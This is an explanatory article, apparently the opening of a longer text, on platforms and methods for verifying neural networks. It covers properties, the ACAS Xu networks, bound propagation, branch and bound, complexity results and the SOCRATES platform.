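# Platforms for Analysing Neural Networks: Tools for Verification and Repair

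## Networks, properties and the tools that check them

A neural network analysis platform is software that checks whether a trained neural network behaves as its users require. The user supplies the network and a property, a precise statement of how the network's outputs must relate to its inputs. The platform runs one or more analysis methods and reports whether the property holds. If it does not, the platform also reports an input that violates it. Some platforms also change the network until the property holds.

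These tools try to address failures that ordinary testing misses. A network learns from examples, and one that scores well on test data can still change its answer when someone alters an image by an amount too small to see. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) observe in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that data alone cannot teach a network to resist such changes, because the requirement covers inputs that appear in no data set. Someone has to state the requirement separately and then check whether the network meets it.

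### A network as a function

A feedforward network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another, layer by layer. Each unit in a layer multiplies the values of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds them up together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. Much of the work on verification concerns one activation function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which keeps a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If Vᵢ is the list of values in hidden layer i, Wᵢ its table of weights and Bᵢ its list of biases, then

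Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ)

with ReLU acting on each entry separately. The last layer usually omits the ReLU. Training sets the weights and biases, and after training they are constants, so a question about the network is a question about a fixed formula.

Here is a network small enough to work out by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
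h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y = h1 + h2

At the input (1, 0) both sums equal 1, so h1 = 1, h2 = 1 and y = 2. At (0, 1) the sums are 1 and −1, and the ReLU turns the second into 0, so y = 1.

One input is enough to disprove the claim that y is at most 1.5 for every allowed input, because (1, 0) gives y = 2. Now suppose the limit is 2.5. The point (1, 0) and the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1) all give 2, which is within this limit. But the square of allowed inputs contains infinitely many points, so testing them one at a time cannot prove that y is at most 2.5 everywhere. A proof needs an argument that covers all the points at once.

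### Properties, and the ACAS Xu networks

Most tools work with properties of a single form. For a network f,

for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

where P, the precondition, says which inputs matter and Q, the postcondition, says what the output must then satisfy. In the example above P is "x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1" and Q is "y ≤ 2.5". A counterexample is an input that meets P and whose output breaks Q. Pham, Li and Sun (2020), in *SOCRATES*, a paper on one of the platforms, use this form to express demands as different as flight safety and fair lending.

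The simplest kind of property is an input-output safety rule, and the best-known rules come from aviation. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises them when to turn. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about the memory available on certified avionics hardware. They then explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used an early prototype of these networks as its test case, and many later tools have used it too.

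A separate network covers each pairing of a previous advisory (five options) with a time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network's five inputs are the distance and angle to the intruding aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its six hidden layers contain 300 ReLU units in total. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

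Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties. The first concerns a distant intruder that is much slower than the aircraft carrying the system:

distance ≥ 55,947.691 ∧ own speed ≥ 1,145 ∧ intruder speed ≤ 60 ⇒ score of "clear of conflict" ≤ 1,500

with distance in feet and speed in feet per second. The third covers an intruder straight ahead and closing, between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, and forbids the network to give "clear of conflict" the best score. The authors' tool, also named Reluplex, proved this third property on all 42 networks to which it applied.

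Two other results show that a failed check can point to a fault in either the network or the property. Property 8 allows only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" when vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left". Reluplex found an input that violated it, which confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table that simulations had already shown. Katz and colleagues expected retraining to remove the disagreement. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so the fault lay in the property. Even a proof of all ten properties would cover only the networks' scores. It would not show that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision, a question Katz and colleagues left for later work.

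Reluplex took about four and a half days of computing to prove property 1 for 41 networks, and it ran out of time on the remaining four. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three of the 13 tools now settle all 186 instances in the competition's version of ACAS Xu, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Each instance is one network and one property, with a time limit of 116 seconds. The instances cover the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. ACAS Xu is still a convenient common test, but it no longer separates the strongest tools.

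### Robustness and fairness

Local robustness is the property that verifiers check most often. It starts from one given input x₀, such as a particular photograph, and requires every input close to it to receive the same label. If L(x) is the label the network gives to x, then

for all x: ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ δ ⇒ L(x) = L(x₀)

The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change in any single input value, so δ = 0.1 on an image allows every pixel value to change by up to 0.1 at once.

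Katz and colleagues tested local robustness on one ACAS Xu network, using five arbitrary points and five values of the distance δ. For the first point they proved robustness at δ = 0.025 and found a counterexample at 0.05, so the largest safe distance lies between the two. For the fifth point they proved robustness at all five distances, but the time rose from 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 to about four hours at δ = 0.1. A proof of local robustness also does not show that the network's labels are correct, because the definition only requires nearby inputs to get the same label as x₀. If the network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the proof guarantees that it makes the same mistake on all nearby images.

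Individual fairness compares two inputs and fixes neither in advance. It requires that two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender or race, get the same result. With xⱼ as the protected attribute:

for all x, x′: xⱼ ≠ x′ⱼ ∧ (xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every i ≠ j) ⇒ L(x) = L(x′)

The idea comes from a more abstract definition by Dwork and colleagues. *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (2020) builds on that definition with a broader version that also allows small differences in the unprotected attributes.

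*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) illustrates the strict version with a toy hiring network. The inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, gender (0 for female, 1 for male) and years of experience from 0 to 5, which makes 60 possible applicants and 30 pairs that differ only in gender. Applicants (5, 0, 5) and (5, 1, 5) both get a positive answer, and (1, 0, 5) and (1, 1, 5) both get a negative one, so the network treats both pairs fairly in this sense. But (1, 0, 3) gets a positive answer and (1, 1, 3) gets a negative one, so that pair is a counterexample.

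Thirty pairs are easy to list, but real input domains can be infinite, and a tool built for local robustness does not carry over directly. Widening δ until the neighbourhood covers every applicant would require the network to give everyone the same answer, and, as Kim and colleagues point out, such a classifier would be useless. *Fairify* (2022) instead encodes two copies of the same network side by side and checks whether their labels can differ, which doubles the number of units to analyse.

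### Verdicts

A tool can return one of three verdicts: proved, violated (with a counterexample), or unknown. Many tools print UNSAT for "proved" and SAT for "violated", which confuses newcomers. The words describe the search for a counterexample. If no input can satisfy "P holds and Q fails", the search problem is unsatisfiable and the property is proved. FairQuant calls a domain "falsified" only if every pair in it gets different labels, and "undecided" if only some pairs do. Under the definitions used here, a single unfair pair is enough for "violated".

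When a verifier returns a counterexample, anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input and checking whether the output violates the property. The DNNV platform (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) does this automatically for each counterexample its verifiers return. A verdict of "proved" that comes without a checkable proof can't be confirmed this way, so its reliability depends on the tool.

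The two standard criteria for judging a verifier are soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. Completeness alone doesn't limit how long a verifier may take. Reluplex, for example, is complete but still timed out on ACAS Xu. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), a complete verifier needs time that can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, whereas an incomplete one uses an approximation that takes less computation but sometimes has to answer "unknown".

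Soundness and completeness can describe a method on paper or the program that implements it, and the program may lack a property that the method has. Katz and colleagues proved their method sound and complete for exact arithmetic. Their program used floating-point numbers for speed, and they acknowledged that its safeguards against rounding error did not guarantee soundness.

### Verifiers, falsifiers, repair tools and platforms

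A verifier tries to prove that a property holds for all inputs in a region. SuperSimple, an entrant in the 2026 competition, is a deliberately simple incomplete verifier. It first searches for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries once to prove the property by computing bounds on the network's values, and if that fails, it stops without an answer. It settled 92 of the 186 instances in the ACAS Xu benchmark.

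A falsifier only searches for counterexamples, so failing to find one proves nothing, however long the search. SobolBox, another 2026 entrant, is a falsifier that samples the inputs and refines the most extreme outputs it finds, but it also answers "proved" when those extremes stay within the allowed limits. For the small network above, this would mean concluding that y never exceeds 2.5 because the highest value found is 2. SobolBox's own description in the competition report calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound".

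A repair tool changes a trained network so that it meets a property or stops making known errors, without training a new network from scratch. Verification does not change the network. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) notes that a verifier can give a formal guarantee about a fair model but does not make an unfair one any fairer. After property 8 failed, the ACAS Xu developers had a precise input on which their network was wrong, but they still had to find a way to fix the network.

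A platform gives several such methods, called its engines, a common format for networks and properties and a common way to run them. The user can then switch from a falsifier to a verifier without describing the task again.

### Why platforms arose

Reluplex shows what the early tools achieved and why they were hard to reuse. It extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints, to handle ReLU units directly. Katz and colleagues compared it with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Reluplex answered all eight, each in at most 93 seconds, while the best of the other solvers answered three.

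Anyone who wanted to use it on another problem met three obstacles. Reluplex read networks only from a text file in its own format. It handled fully connected networks with ReLU units and no other kind. And the properties sat inside the program's code, so a new kind of property meant new programming. Later tools removed some of these limits and added formats of their own. Shriver and colleagues listed the inputs that 13 verifiers accepted in 2021, among them these:

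| Verifier | Format for networks | Format for properties |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | its own text format | written into the program |
| Neurify | its own text format | written into the program |
| Planet | RLV | RLV |
| MIPVerify | its own Julia interface | its own Julia interface |
| DeepPoly | part of ONNX, or two formats of its own | its own Python interface |
| Marabou | Reluplex's format, or part of ONNX | its own Python interface |

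Incompatible formats led to duplicated work and missing comparisons. To try other verifiers on ACAS Xu, researchers had to convert the benchmark into RLV for one group of tools and into ONNX for another, and for the ONNX group they also had to hard-code the properties again. The DAVE networks that came with Neurify were another promising benchmark, but other verifiers did not use them because of their format. Pham and colleagues add that each tool tended to check one property, even when its method could handle more. For instance, a search for robustness failures needs little change to look for unfair pairs, but the code for each was in a separate repository with its own assumptions.

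ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) solved part of the problem by providing a common file format for networks. It stores a network as a graph of operations together with its weights, and popular training frameworks such as PyTorch can export to it. ONNX was developed outside the verification field and cannot store properties, so researchers later developed a companion format for them, VNN-LIB. With ONNX as its input, DNNV could translate a task into the format each verifier required and replace unsupported parts of a network with equivalent supported ones. This raised the share of existing benchmarks that its verifiers could handle from 30% to 74% without changing the verifiers, so much of the earlier limit had come from input formats rather than verification methods.

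A shared file format does not guarantee that two tools will accept the same network or interpret it the same way. In 2021 Marabou supported 12 ONNX operations and nnenum 15, so a valid ONNX file could work in one tool and fail in the other. Cordeiro and colleagues raise the more basic problem that ONNX has no formal semantics. Its documentation describes convolution, the basic operation of most image networks, in one sentence without a mathematical definition. For several other operations, it refers readers to other software for the details. Two verifiers could therefore, in principle, analyse slightly different functions when given the same file.

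## What can be proved about a network

To prove that y never exceeds 2.5 in the small network from the previous section, a verifier computes limits on the network's values that hold for all allowed inputs. If the upper limit on y is 2.5 or less, the property holds. If it is higher, the result is inconclusive, because the limit may be higher than y's true maximum.

### Bounding the output

Interval arithmetic takes the least computation to find such a limit. It carries a lowest and a highest value through the network one layer at a time. Both inputs lie in [−1, 1], so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie in [−2, 2]. The ReLU turns each of these ranges into [0, 2], and adding them puts y between 0 and 4. Since 4 is more than 2.5, the proof fails.

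The limit of 4 would require h1 and h2 to reach 2 at the same input. But h1 = 2 only at (1, 1), and h2 = 2 only at (1, −1). Intervals do not account for the two units sharing their inputs.

Linear bounds do keep that record. Write z for the sum that enters a ReLU and h for the value that leaves it, and suppose that the tool already knows limits l ≤ z ≤ u. Then:

- if l ≥ 0, h = z
- if u ≤ 0, h = 0
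- if l < 0 < u, αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

The upper line in the third case joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph is flat and then turns upwards, so it never rises above that line. The lower line, αz, is valid because it lies between 0 and z, and h is never below either. Units in the third case are called unstable, and the method loses precision only at these units.

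With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is 0.5z + 1. Applying it to both hidden units gives

y ≤ 0.5(x1 + x2) + 1 + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1 = x1 + 2

The x2 terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals. Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 3. This bound is tighter than 4 but still does not prove the property.

In a deeper network, the tool starts from the output and works backwards. It replaces each unit in the last hidden layer with one of its lines, collects the terms, and repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain. For an upper limit on y, it uses a unit's upper line where the unit has a positive weight in the expression and its lower line where the weight is negative. Methods of this kind are generally called bound propagation. The best known are CROWN and DeepPoly, which both keep one lower and one upper line per unit.

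### Splitting into cases

When a limit is too loose, the tool can use branch and bound, which divides the problem and bounds each part separately. In the example, it can split on the sign of the sum entering the first ReLU.

1. If x1 + x2 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0. That leaves y = h2, which is at most 2, and the case is closed.
2. If x1 + x2 ≥ 0, then h1 = x1 + x2 exactly. With the upper line for h2, y ≤ 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1, which can still reach 3. So the tool splits again, on the sign of x1 − x2.
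   - If x1 − x2 ≤ 0, then h2 = 0 and y = x1 + x2, which is at most 2.
   - If x1 − x2 ≥ 0, then y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1, which is at most 2.

The three cases cover the whole square, and y is at most 2 in each, so the property holds. Two signs allow four combinations, but three cases were enough because the tool proved the bound in the first case without splitting it.

This procedure is complete for ReLU networks. Once the tool has fixed the sign at every ReLU, the network is a linear function on a region with straight edges, and linear programming finds its exact maximum there. If this maximum is within the limit, the limit holds throughout the region; otherwise, the point where the maximum occurs is a counterexample. With a limit of 1.5, for instance, the last case would give a counterexample with x1 = 1 and y = 2. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ sign patterns, so the search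 must end, though it may take too long to be practical.

A tool can instead split the input region. If it divides the square into strips with x2 between c and d, interval arithmetic gives y ≤ (1 + d) + (1 − c) = 2 + (d − c) on each strip. Four strips of width 0.5 therefore prove that y is at most 2.5. Proving that y is at most 2.1 would take 20 strips, and no number of strips would prove the true bound of 2, which three sign cases were enough to prove. Input splitting also takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs, as with images. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the verifier PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger ReLU networks.

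### What current verifiers add

Most progress since Reluplex has come from computing tighter bounds, so that verifiers need fewer splits. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines several techniques for doing this and is a good introduction to them.

The first improvement, α-CROWN, concerns the slope α of the lower line, which may be any number from 0 to 1. Take a new claim about the same network, that y is never less than x1. Putting in the lower lines gives

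y − x1 ≥ (α₁ + α₂ − 1)x1 + (α₁ − α₂)x2

where α₁ and α₂ are the slopes for the two units. With both slopes at 0, the right-hand side can fall to −1, and the same happens with both at 1. With both at 0.5 it is always 0, and the claim is proved without any split. α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment that trains networks. Ladner and colleagues note that it adjusts the bounds on the hidden layers and on the output together.

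β-CROWN makes use of the conditions that splitting creates. Suppose that the tool is working on the case x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and has to bound the expression 2x1 + x2. Over the whole square this reaches 3, but it does so at (1, 1), which the case excludes. Within the case x1 + x2 is never positive, so subtracting β(x1 + x2), with β at least 0, can only raise the expression. The new expression is therefore still a valid upper limit. With β = 1 it becomes just x1, which is at most 1. The tool gets the benefit of the split condition and still only has to maximise over a simple box.

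Another approach hands the problem to a mixed-integer programming solver, a general-purpose program for linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU gets a switch a that is either 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. The solver first allows fractional switches, which makes the problem easy to solve but the bound loose. At the input (1, 0) it can set both switches to 0.75, which allows h1 = h2 = 1.5 and y = 3, the same limit as before. α,β-CROWN uses this encoding for smaller networks, and takes l and u from α-CROWN because narrower ranges make the constraints tighter.

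Cutting planes are extra inequalities that remove some of these fractional solutions but keep every real behaviour of the network. In the example, h1 ≤ 1 + x2 always holds, because when the first unit is on, h1 = x1 + x2 and x1 is at most 1, and when it is off, h1 = 0 and 1 + x2 is not negative. Similarly, h2 ≤ 1 − x2. At (1, 0) these inequalities limit each unit to at most 1, which rules out the value 1.5. Adding them gives y ≤ 2 everywhere, again without a split. GCP-CROWN is the part of α,β-CROWN that adds such inequalities to bound propagation.

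NeuralSAT uses DPLL(T), a method from solvers for logical formulas that combines a logic search with a specialised checker. It treats each ReLU as either on or off, fixes these settings one at a time, and uses bounds to check whether a violation is still possible. If no violation is possible, NeuralSAT identifies the settings that caused the conflict and records a rule that excludes that combination, a technique called conflict-driven clause learning.

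In the example, NeuralSAT would look for an input with y above 2.5. If the first unit is off, y is at most 2, so NeuralSAT would record the rule that the first unit must be on. The same is true of the second unit. With both on, y = 2x1, which is also at most 2, so no settings remain and the property is proved. Two units are too few to show the benefit of recording rules. In a large network, a rule such as "units 3 and 17 cannot both be off" excludes that pair from the rest of the search, whereas ordinary branch and bound might run into the same conflict thousands of times.

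The size of the gain varies with the problem. Kaulen and colleagues include a report by the α,β-CROWN team on its Clip-and-Verify method, which discards parts of a case that the bounds have already settled. The method cut problem size and total running time by more than half when the team verified functions that certify a controller's stability. SuperSimple, which stops after α-CROWN and never branches, settled about half of the ACAS Xu instances.

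### Zonotopes and star sets

Some verifiers carry a geometric shape through the network rather than lines for each unit. The NNV platform is built on one such shape, the star set. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define it as all points of the form

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where Pα ≤ q

Here c is a centre, the v's are directions, and the α's set how far to go in each direction (they are unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN). The condition Pα ≤ q is a list of linear constraints on the α's. A zonotope is the simpler case in which each α ranges freely between −1 and 1.

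The input square is a zonotope with centre (0, 0) and directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first layer maps it to the points (α₁ + α₂, α₁ − α₂), which form a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Interval arithmetic would use the full square from −2 to 2 in each coordinate, including the unreachable corner (2, 2). Zonotopes and stars lose no precision in linear layers, because the tool only has to transform the centre and the directions.

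At an unstable ReLU, a zonotope has to cover the bent graph with a band between two parallel lines. On [−2, 2] the usual band runs from 0.5z to 0.5z + 1, which gives bounds of −1 and 3 on y in the example. A star set can hold extra constraints, so an approximate star also keeps h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, which raises the lower limit on y to its true value of 0. An exact star method performs the case analysis above by splitting the set at each unstable ReLU into one part for each sign, so the number of sets can double at every split. Zonotopes need little enough computation that the verifier CORA processes them in large batches on graphics processors.

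Tumlin and colleagues ran several of these methods on 20 instances of ACAS Xu property 3, with a limit of 15 minutes each. The interval bounds come from a verification library by MathWorks, which makes MATLAB.

| Method | Proved | Violated | Unknown | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0 | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| Relaxed star (coarser and cheaper) | 1 | 2 | 17 | 0 |
| Approximate star | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
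| Exact star | 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 |

Intervals proved nothing, even on these small networks. The exact method is complete, yet it settled two fewer instances than the approximate method, which took less than a second on average. A user with a deadline may therefore do better with an incomplete method. NNV's competition strategy accordingly leaves exact analysis until last. It first runs the network on sample inputs to look for counterexamples, then tries its approximations from coarse to fine.

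### Why the problem is hard

An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ sign patterns. For ReLU networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, which helps explain why nobody has found a complete method that always avoids this kind of exponential growth.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. NP-complete questions are the hardest in the class, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every question in NP. The reverse question, "does the property hold?", is coNP-complete (Bollig, 2026, *Verification of Neural Networks*), so its "no" answers have short certificates.

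Katz and colleagues published the NP-completeness result together with Reluplex. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) accepted the result but found and closed gaps in both halves of the proof.

The first half has to show that the question is in NP. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the certificate, but a counterexample is an input made of real numbers, and their proof put no limit on how many digits these might need. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. The list is short, and once it is fixed, checking for a counterexample means solving a linear program, which takes polynomial time. Branching on signs is complete for the same reason. The difficulty therefore comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number stays below a fixed limit, the whole problem takes polynomial time,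 however many inputs the network has.

The second half has to show that the question is as hard as anything in NP. The proof turns a known NP-complete puzzle, 3SAT, into a question about a network. A 3SAT puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and asks whether some assignment makes every clause true. The network gets one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "A or B or not C" it computes

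1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − (1 − C))

which is 0 if all three parts are false and 1 otherwise. Adding up the results for k clauses gives k exactly when every clause is true.

This works only if the inputs are 0 or 1, and a network also accepts everything in between. So the construction adds a check for each input r:

ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5

The check equals 0 only at r = 0 and r = 1. An input therefore solves the puzzle if all checks are 0 and the clauses add up to k, so a fast verifier would also solve the puzzle quickly. The check in Katz and colleagues' original proof accepted fractional inputs. They also corrected this themselves in a later version.

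Keeping the network small or simple does not make the problem much easier. Sälzer and Lange show that it is still NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) with a single hidden layer and one output. It is also NP-hard when all weights and biases come from three values (zero, one positive number and one negative number). *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that the problem is NP-complete for networks with at most four units in each layer.

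Bournez and colleagues also consider a network whose output becomes its next input, as can happen when a network controls a machine, and ask whether it ever reaches a given set of states. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can answer this for every network, because such networks can simulate any computer program, and the question then includes whether an arbitrary program ever halts. Proving something about one pass through a controller is therefore much easier than proving something about everything the controller will ever do.

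NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Unless P = NP, every complete verifier will be slow on some ReLU networks, and faster hardware will only postpone the slowdown to larger problems. The networks people actually train may not be among these bad cases. The best tools settle all of ACAS Xu despite the 91-digit number of patterns, because bounds fix many signs in advance and close most cases early. The number of unstable units matters more than the size of the network. A wider input region usually leaves more units unstable, which fits the steep rise in running time that Katz and colleagues saw when they increased the distance in their robustness tests.

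The theorem also does not apply to incomplete methods such as bound propagation, which takes polynomial time on any ReLU network.

### Sigmoid, tanh and softmax

Splitting on signs works because a ReLU consists of two straight pieces. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = eᶻ/(eᶻ + 1), and tanh are curved everywhere, so a straight line never fits either one exactly, however finely a tool divides the range of z.

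For example, suppose a network with one input x has the output σ(x) + σ(−x), which equals 1 for every x. A tool that bounds both terms by straight lines always gets an upper limit above 1, because each line must rise above its curve somewhere. With enough splits, the tool can prove that the output is at most 1.01, but it can never prove that the output is at most 1.

No one knows whether any method can exactly verify all networks with activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, prove that exact verification with a set of activation functions that includes these two is equivalent to an open problem that the logician Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses addition, multiplication and the exponential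 function. *Verisig* (2018) shows that verifying sigmoid networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. For networks with one hidden layer, the proof needs only mild assumptions about the weights.

Bournez and colleagues make the problem manageable again by allowing a small tolerance, δ. The tool must return "yes" if some output comes within δ of the forbidden region, and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. Their definition leaves out the cases in between. With this tolerance, the problem is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and most other common activation functions, so it is about as hard as for ReLU. The loss of precision matters little in engineering, because nobody should want to certify a system with no safety margin.

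Softmax raises a further difficulty because it mixes several values. It turns a list of scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + … + e^(xₙ))

Softmax is often harmless as the last layer. It keeps the scores in the same order, so a tool that checks local robustness can drop it and compare the scores directly. If the requirement is on a probability, the order of the scores is not enough. With two classes, "p₁ is at least 0.9" means x₁ − x₂ ≥ ln 9, which is linear, but with three or more classes the boundary is curved. In a transformer, the architecture behind language models, softmax is in the middle of the network and its results multiply other values, so a tool cannot drop it. PyRAT and α,β-CROWN can bound such layers, and α,β-CROWN can also split on curved functions. But the argument that made sign splitting complete no longer applies, and PyRAT's developers claim completeness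 only for ReLU networks.

### Guarantees from samples

For networks that are too large for any of these methods, NNV and its Python successor n2v offer a probabilistic mode based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns observed errors into a margin for future ones. In NNV it works as follows:

1. The tool draws random inputs from the allowed region and trains a simpler model, the surrogate, to imitate the network on them.
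2. It computes the set of outputs that the surrogate can produce over the whole region.
3. It draws a second random sample, the calibration set, and measures how far the surrogate's output is from the network's on each input.
4. It enlarges the surrogate's output set by a margin based on the largest of these errors.
5. If the enlarged set contains no forbidden output, it reports that the property holds.

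Tumlin and colleagues state the guarantee for a calibration set of 9,230 inputs. If D is the distribution from which the tool draws its samples, f the network and R the enlarged set, then with confidence of at least 99.9%,

the probability that f(x) lies in R, for a new input x drawn from D, is at least 99.9%

The second percentage, the coverage, is the share of inputs that the set accounts for. The first allows for the chance that the calibration set contains too few of the inputs on which the surrogate does badly.

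Numbers like 9,230 come from a short calculation. Suppose the margin is the second-largest error in the calibration set. The margin is too small if more than 0.1% of all inputs have a larger error. This can happen only if at most one of the 9,230 samples is among those inputs, and the chance of that is just under 0.1%, whereas with 9,229 samples it would be just over.

This is much weaker than a proof, because up to 0.1% of inputs may have outputs outside the set, and nothing limits what those outputs are. In the small network, the claim "y is at most 1.999" is false, since (1, 0) gives 2. But if D is uniform over the square, only about 0.025% of inputs violate it. A set that leaves out all of their outputs would still meet the 99.9% requirement, so the tool could report that the claim holds.

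The guarantee also covers only new inputs drawn from D, as the samples were, and these may differ greatly from the inputs the system receives in use. An attacker searches for the rare inputs that fail instead of drawing inputs at random. Local robustness is often meant to rule out such attacks, but 99.9% coverage gives little indication of whether an attacker would succeed.

In return, the method's running time depends mainly on the network's own running time, and hardly at all on the number of unstable units. Tumlin and colleagues applied it to three properties of TinyYOLO, a network that finds objects in images, and each took about two minutes. But according to *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025), an inaccurate surrogate makes the output set needlessly large, though still valid, and computing the output set of a ReLU surrogate often runs out of memory.

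NNV printed UNSAT for all three TinyYOLO properties, but Tumlin and colleagues explain that in the mode used here the verdict holds only with the stated coverage and confidence. NNV prints the same word after a real proof, so a report of an UNSAT result from NNV or n2v should always name the mode that produced it.

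## SOCRATES, a platform examined in detail

Pham and colleagues built SOCRATES at Singapore Management University (SMU) and described it in 2020. It has about 2,400 lines of Python, few enough to examine in detail. They wrote two engines for it, one that searches for counterexamples and one that estimates how common they are. Neither can prove that a property holds. The property language still deserves attention because it can express requirements that most verifiers of the time did not accept. The engines' results on the ACAS Xu networks, for which Reluplex had already determined many of the answers, deserve attention too.

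### The task file and the program

The user describes a task in a single JSON file, which is plain text organised into named entries. In the paper's main example, the network classifies 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset.

| Entry | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| model: shape | one input of 784 numbers, one per pixel |
| model: bounds | every number between 0 and 1 |
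| model: layers | two layers of 50 ReLU units, then ten outputs with softmax |
| assert | local robustness around one image of a 7, with δ = 0.1 |
| solver | the falsifier |
| display | show any counterexample as a 28 × 28 image |

A parser checks that the file is consistent, for instance that each table of weights fits the size of the previous layer. It then publishes the task inside the program with the network's type and size and the type of property, which determine which engines can take the task. A display module shows the result as an image, a text, a list of features or a pair of inputs. In the example, the falsifier took about a second to find an image that is within the permitted distance but that the network no longer labels 7.

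Each engine is a separate Python class whose main function, `solve`, takes a network and a property. Each layer type is also a class, and its main function, `apply`, computes the layer's output from its input. Adding a layer type does not require changing the two original engines, because they only run the network and, in the falsifier's case, use gradients that a library computes automatically. A verifier based on bound propagation would be harder to extend, since it needs a bounding rule for each new layer type.

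The format covers fully connected, convolutional and max-pooling layers, as well as residual blocks, which add a layer's input back to its output. It also covers three kinds of recurrent layer, which read a sequence such as a sentence one item at a time. For a recurrent network, the shape entry includes the length of the sequence, so (5, 80) means five vectors of 80 numbers each. The bounds entry gives only the lowest and highest value for each input. It cannot require whole numbers, which causes problems when analysing fairness.

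Pham and colleagues knew about ONNX but thought it lacked features that verification needs, so they defined their own format. This added to the incompatible formats they had complained about. SOCRATES can also load a saved PyTorch model from a path given in the file, so users don't have to write out the weights.

### The property language

Every property has the form introduced earlier, P ⇒ Q for all inputs, and the grammar defines what P and Q may contain:

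```
property    :=  for all x, y, ... :  P ⇒ Q
P, Q        :=  A ∧ B  |  A ∨ B  |  comparison
comparison  :=  f ⋈ g,  where ⋈ is one of  >  ≥  <  ≤  =  ≠
f, g        :=  inputs and constants, combined with
                M, L, N, [i], d₀, d₂, d∞
```

M gives the network's output scores, and L gives the label, which is the position of the highest score (or the lowest, in another version of L). N is any linear function, and [i] selects entry i of a list, counting from 0. The three distances are d₀, the number of entries that differ; d₂, the straight-line distance; and d∞, the largest change in any single entry.

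The grammar has no "not" and does not need one, because the list includes the opposite of each comparison. It also lacks "there exists", so a bank could not use SOCRATES to state that every rejected applicant has some affordable way of getting accepted. Pham and colleagues left such statements out because nested quantifiers would make the properties much harder to check.

Property 2 of ACAS Xu is a typical reachability property:

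x[0] ≥ 55,947.691 ∧ x[3] ≥ 1,145 ∧ x[4] ≤ 60 ⇒ L(x) ≠ 0

Entries 0, 3 and 4 are the distance, the aircraft's own speed and the intruder's speed, and label 0 is "clear of conflict". ACAS Xu selects the advisory with the lowest score, so the highest score marks the worst advisory. The property therefore requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst advisory when the intruder is far away and slow.

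In this notation, the two properties defined earlier and a new one, global robustness, are

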